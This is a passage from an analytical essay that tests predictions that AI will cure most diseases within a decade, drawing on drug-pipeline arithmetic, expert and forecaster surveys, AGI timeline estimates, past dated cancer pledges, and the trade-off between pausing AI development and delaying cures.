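| Scenario | Candidates per year | Share approved | Approvals per year | Time per drug |
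|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 630 | 7.9% | 50 | 12 years |
| Twice as many candidates | 1,260 | 7.9% | 100 | 12 years |
| Success rate also doubles | 1,260 | 15.8% | 200 | 12 years |
| Five times as many candidates, success rate doubled | 3,150 | 15.8% | 500 | 12 years |

The last scenario gives a tenfold gain, although no single step in it is ten times better than today. So far the industry expects far less. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports a survey suggesting that the number of new drug programmes could grow by more than 10% in three to five years. AI-discovered drugs also started from a small base, making up 67 of the 6,147 drugs in clinical development (about 1%) in a 2024 analysis cited by IntuitionLabs.

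Extra drugs also take time to appear. If, from January 2027, researchers started ten times as many projects that would eventually succeed, the FDA would still approve 50 drugs a year until the first of these finished, and 500 a year after that. The number of approvals between August 2026 and August 2036 would therefore depend heavily on how long each drug takes to develop.

| Time per drug | First extra approvals | Approvals in the decade | Equivalent at today's pace |
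|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | January 2039 | 500 | 10 years |
| 7.95 years | December 2034 | About 1,250 | 25 years |
| 4.2 years | March 2031 | About 2,900 | 59 years |
| 1.2 years | March 2028 | About 4,300 | 86 years |

The table leaves out drugs already in trials, some of which would also arrive sooner if trials became shorter. It also counts a cure and a slightly better painkiller as one approval each, so fewer but excellent drugs could do more good than the table suggests. Still, it shows that if progress means approved medicines, the 2024 prediction of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 requires both more drugs and shorter trials. Ten times as many drugs would be enough over a century, but within a decade most would still be in trials. If progress means discoveries in biology, as it does in much of Amodei's essay, the prediction is considerably easier to meet.

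His claim on *60 Minutes* that medical progress could become ten times faster has no fixed deadline, so a rise in drugs per year could eventually satisfy it. The September 2026 wording, that AI might cure most diseases in 5 to 10 years, would require a much shorter time per drug and at least one success for most diseases. Extra candidates would make a success more likely, because researchers could try several targets for each disease at once. If the first round failed, researchers could learn from it and finish a second attempt by August 2036 at 4.2 years per drug, but not at 7.95 years.

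For these diseases to become "relics of the past" in less than a decade, as described in the video for investors, all this would have to happen with enough time left to treat nearly everyone.

### Doctors and drug makers reply

Medical experts responded quickly to the investor video. According to Constantin, Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, said that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible. TechSpot reports that other experts accepted that AI could play an important part in fighting cancer and Alzheimer's, but saw no chance of a complete cure within a decade because trials take so long.

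Some of these critics are enthusiastic about AI. The cardiologist Eric Topol studies its use in health care and considers himself a Hassabis "superfan", according to The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*. In a post that Marcus reproduces, Topol wrote that "curing all these diseases in the next 10 years is impossible", but added that he was very optimistic about AI's effect on health. Rod Wong, a doctor who calls himself an AI bull, expects development to become much shorter but points to required steps, such as animal studies and manufacturing.

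David Ricks of Eli Lilly, who had doubted general-purpose models in the spring, thought Amodei's outcome would be amazing but was "not likely". He wrote that biology is still largely unmapped and that randomized trials in people are the slowest part of the process. He expected steady, incremental progress. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer drug company, noted that a drug entering trials today reaches patients in the 2030s. He thought it realistic that advanced cancer could become a chronic disease people live with, as HIV has.

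Trial times are a good reason to doubt the deadline, but they alone don't make it impossible. A powerful drug already in human testing could win approval well before 2036, as the fast approvals of imatinib and osimertinib show. The critics have a stronger argument because Amodei predicted that four large groups of disease would all disappear. Even if each group had an independent 50% chance of disappearing in time, which is far more than most of these doctors would grant, the chance of all four disappearing would be only about 6%. A general breakthrough in biology could raise that figure by helping against several groups at once.

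Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called such projections "complete BS". His evidence, as Shrivastav reports it, is that Vertex evaluated about 50 AI companies asked to analyse 10,000 compounds, and none produced a viable drug by itself. This is a useful warning about marketing, but it concerns the early stage, where AI has since improved most. AI can also save a company time without working alone.

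Other technology leaders are about as optimistic as Amodei. Hassabis has spoken of an "end of disease" within the next decade. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, predicted in early November 2026 that AI would make significant strides in biology and health, including treatment, over the following 12 to 18 months. That period ends in about May 2028, but "significant strides" is vague enough that he will probably be able to say he was right.

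### What forecasters expect

Forecasting panels are a useful comparison because most of their members do not sell AI or drugs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts what share of sales of recently approved American drugs would come from AI-discovered ones. Their median answers were 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, expected 45% in 2040, and the public expected 15%. The experts disagreed widely. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter put the 2040 share at 50% and the least optimistic quarter at 10%.

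The optimists pointed to high success rates in phase 1 and to the chance that a single blockbuster would dominate sales. The pessimists expected the usual failures in phase 2, slow adoption by drug companies and more treatments for rare diseases, which bring in little money. In the summer of 2025, some also gave as a reason that no AI-discovered drug had entered phase 3, but at least one had by late 2026. Diogo Rau, Eli Lilly's chief digital officer, predicted in Quartz's *Optimism for AI-powered drug discovery is rising* that such a drug could reach the market by 2030. If zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered, that could happen as early as March 2027.

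AI could discover every new drug without making patients healthier any sooner, so none of this measures how fast medicine improves. The panel's later questions come closer to measuring that. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panellists predicted American life expectancy and deaths from three infections, assuming first slow and then rapid AI progress by 2030.

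| Expert median | 2023 | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | About 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |

Ten extra years of life would be an enormous benefit, about what the United States has gained since 1950. But the experts expected it in 2100, whereas Amodei suggested at Davos that lifespans might double within a decade. Even when a drug can cure a disease, many people may still die of it. Drugs can already cure most cases of tuberculosis and malaria, and many of the experts thought deaths stayed high more because of poverty and weak health systems than because of a lack of treatments. Some of them expected AI to help mainly by making poor countries richer.

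In late 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will age-adjusted cancer deaths per 100,000 people in the US go down* gave a 45% chance that the death rate would halve before 2051. That would take a fall of about 2.6% a year for 26 years, compared with the recent 1.5%. So they thought a marked acceleration almost as likely as not, but there were only 19 of them, and halving the rate in 26 years is far less demanding than cutting it by 95% in a decade.

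Bettors on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, were more hopeful. In late 2025, on the question *The FDA will approve an AI developed cure*, they gave a 55% chance that this would happen before 2030 for a major illness with no previous cure. The rules require a complete cure in more than half of cases, without continuous treatment. The 55% estimate looks too high because the AI-discovered drugs nearest to approval treat psoriasis, lung scarring and asthma, and patients would have to keep taking them. However, the rules allow any such cure if its makers credit AI with key steps of the discovery or treatment, so a personalised vaccine might qualify if it proved to be a cure.

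Forecasters have also underestimated AI itself. In *Wave 2*, experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2027. In November 2026, mathematicians had a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI. This is a reason to raise the estimates for tasks that depend mostly on thinking, such as finding a target. It is much weaker evidence about trials or poverty, the panel's main reasons for caution.

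### When the 5 to 10 years begin

Amodei's 2024 prediction counts from the arrival of powerful AI, so its deadline depends on when that arrival is forecast. His definition of powerful AI, which he repeated in January 2026, includes proving unsolved theorems and writing difficult software, and AI can now do both. It is much harder to check whether AI has also surpassed Nobel Prize winners in biology.

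In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved his AI forecast to an earlier date. Largely because of AI's progress in mathematics, he now expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

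The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost. Panellists predicted when most of them would agree that AGI exists. Experts gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, their median date was 2050, with a one in four chance of 2039 or earlier.

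| Forecast | Powerful AI, or something like it | 5 to 10 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026 | Perhaps 2027–2028, possibly much later | 2032–2038 |
| Patel, November 2026 | By 2030 | 2035–2040 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | 2040 | 2045–2050 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | 2052–2057 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | 2055–2060 |

These people are predicting slightly different events. The panel's definition requires less brilliance than Amodei's but covers every kind of office work, and waiting for a majority to agree adds a delay. The panellists also answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results, and the survey's own tracking suggests they underestimated the pace of progress. They expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks of 3 to 4 hours with 80% reliability, but a preview of Anthropic's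 Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in early May.

Even with Patel's date, the period would end between 2035 and 2040, so someone can agree with him about AI, accept Amodei's 2024 argument in full and still expect cancer to be common in November 2036. But medical research can speed up before the period begins. Today's models already save time in the laboratory, and trials that begin in 2027 will produce results whether or not powerful AI has arrived.

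### Earlier predictions with dates

People can closely check one of Amodei's earlier predictions, made in early 2025, that AI would soon write up to 90% of software code. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, puts the window at six to nine months and writes that by January 2026 the prediction was largely true at Anthropic, but that AI wrote 20% to 40% of the code at most other businesses. Anthropic later reported in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026.

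Kahn concludes that Amodei has been largely accurate about when AI would gain certain abilities, but less accurate about its effects on the world. That is a fair reading, and it gives reason to doubt the medical prediction. Software is close to the ideal case for rapid change because programmers can test new code within minutes and use it without a regulator's permission. If other companies lagged well behind Anthropic even in software, hospitals and drug companies will probably lag further.

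Promises to defeat cancer by a set date have a poor record. In 1970 a resolution in the US Congress called for the conquest of cancer by 1976, the country's 200th anniversary. In 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, the director of the National Cancer Institute, set a goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. He hoped that people would live with cancers they could control, a more modest goal than making the disease vanish, and he allowed 12 years, longer than Amodei does. In 2015 about 596,000 Americans died of cancer. At the average pace since 2001, the age-adjusted death rate would have fallen by about 17% over those 12 years.

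Two failed promises don't prove that Amodei's is wrong, particularly when people remember them because they failed. Amodei can also point to a cause of faster progress that did not exist in 1970 or 2003. But von Eschenbach could point to a new cause too, because scientists were just completing the human genome and many expected that knowing the genes would quickly lead to treatments. That knowledge did lead to treatments, including osimertinib, but only over the following decades and for some cancers.

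### Whether slowing AI would delay cures

If powerful AI brings cures sooner, slowing it down could lead to more deaths. Emma Pierson, the AI professor with a high inherited risk of breast cancer, accepts that possibility but would still prefer to wait. In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she recalls meeting Amodei when she was 20 and he was working on early cancer detection. He warned her away from screening companies that made exaggerated claims.

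Part of her argument is that a delay would slow cures less than people fear. A chess program can play itself endlessly and learn from every game, but cancer researchers have limited data and cannot experiment freely on patients. She also thinks scientists haven't made full use of the AI they already have. Her other reason is that powerful AI will affect far more than medicine, and she doesn't think institutions are ready for it.

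The usual reply is that delay has victims whom nobody counts, because they die of diseases that a later treatment would have cured. Economists who criticise slow drug approval call this the "invisible graveyard". The Center for Humane Technology's podcast presents the argument in order to dispute it, but the reply is better than its critics allow. Slow trials do not make a delay harmless. If AI finds a drug a year later and the trials still take 7.5 years, patients get the drug a year later. A rough estimate of the cost is:

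extra deaths ≈ deaths per year × share the cures would prevent × years by which the cures are late

Transformer's weekly figure for cancer deaths worldwide comes to about 9.8 million a year. If the cures would eventually prevent half of these deaths, and a one-year slowdown in AI delayed the cures by six months, about 2.4 million more people would die of cancer. A five-week delay would mean almost half a million more deaths.

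How late they would be depends on which kind of AI slows down. The Argument distinguishes specialised tools such as AlphaFold from general language models, and a government could in principle restrict only the largest general models. Researchers could also use the slowdown to collect data that later models will need. But the two kinds of AI are harder to separate than they were, because general models now run the specialised tools. Claude's success rate in protein design roughly doubled between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.1, and a pause between those two models would have delayed that gain.

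Pierson's side can similarly calculate that 2.4 million lives is about 0.03% of the world's population. If a year's pause lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than 0.03 percentage points, it would save more lives on average than were lost to the delay. People who think AI could be that dangerous will consider this a small reduction to ask for. Their opponents doubt that a pause would lower the risk at all, since less careful developers might use the year to catch up.
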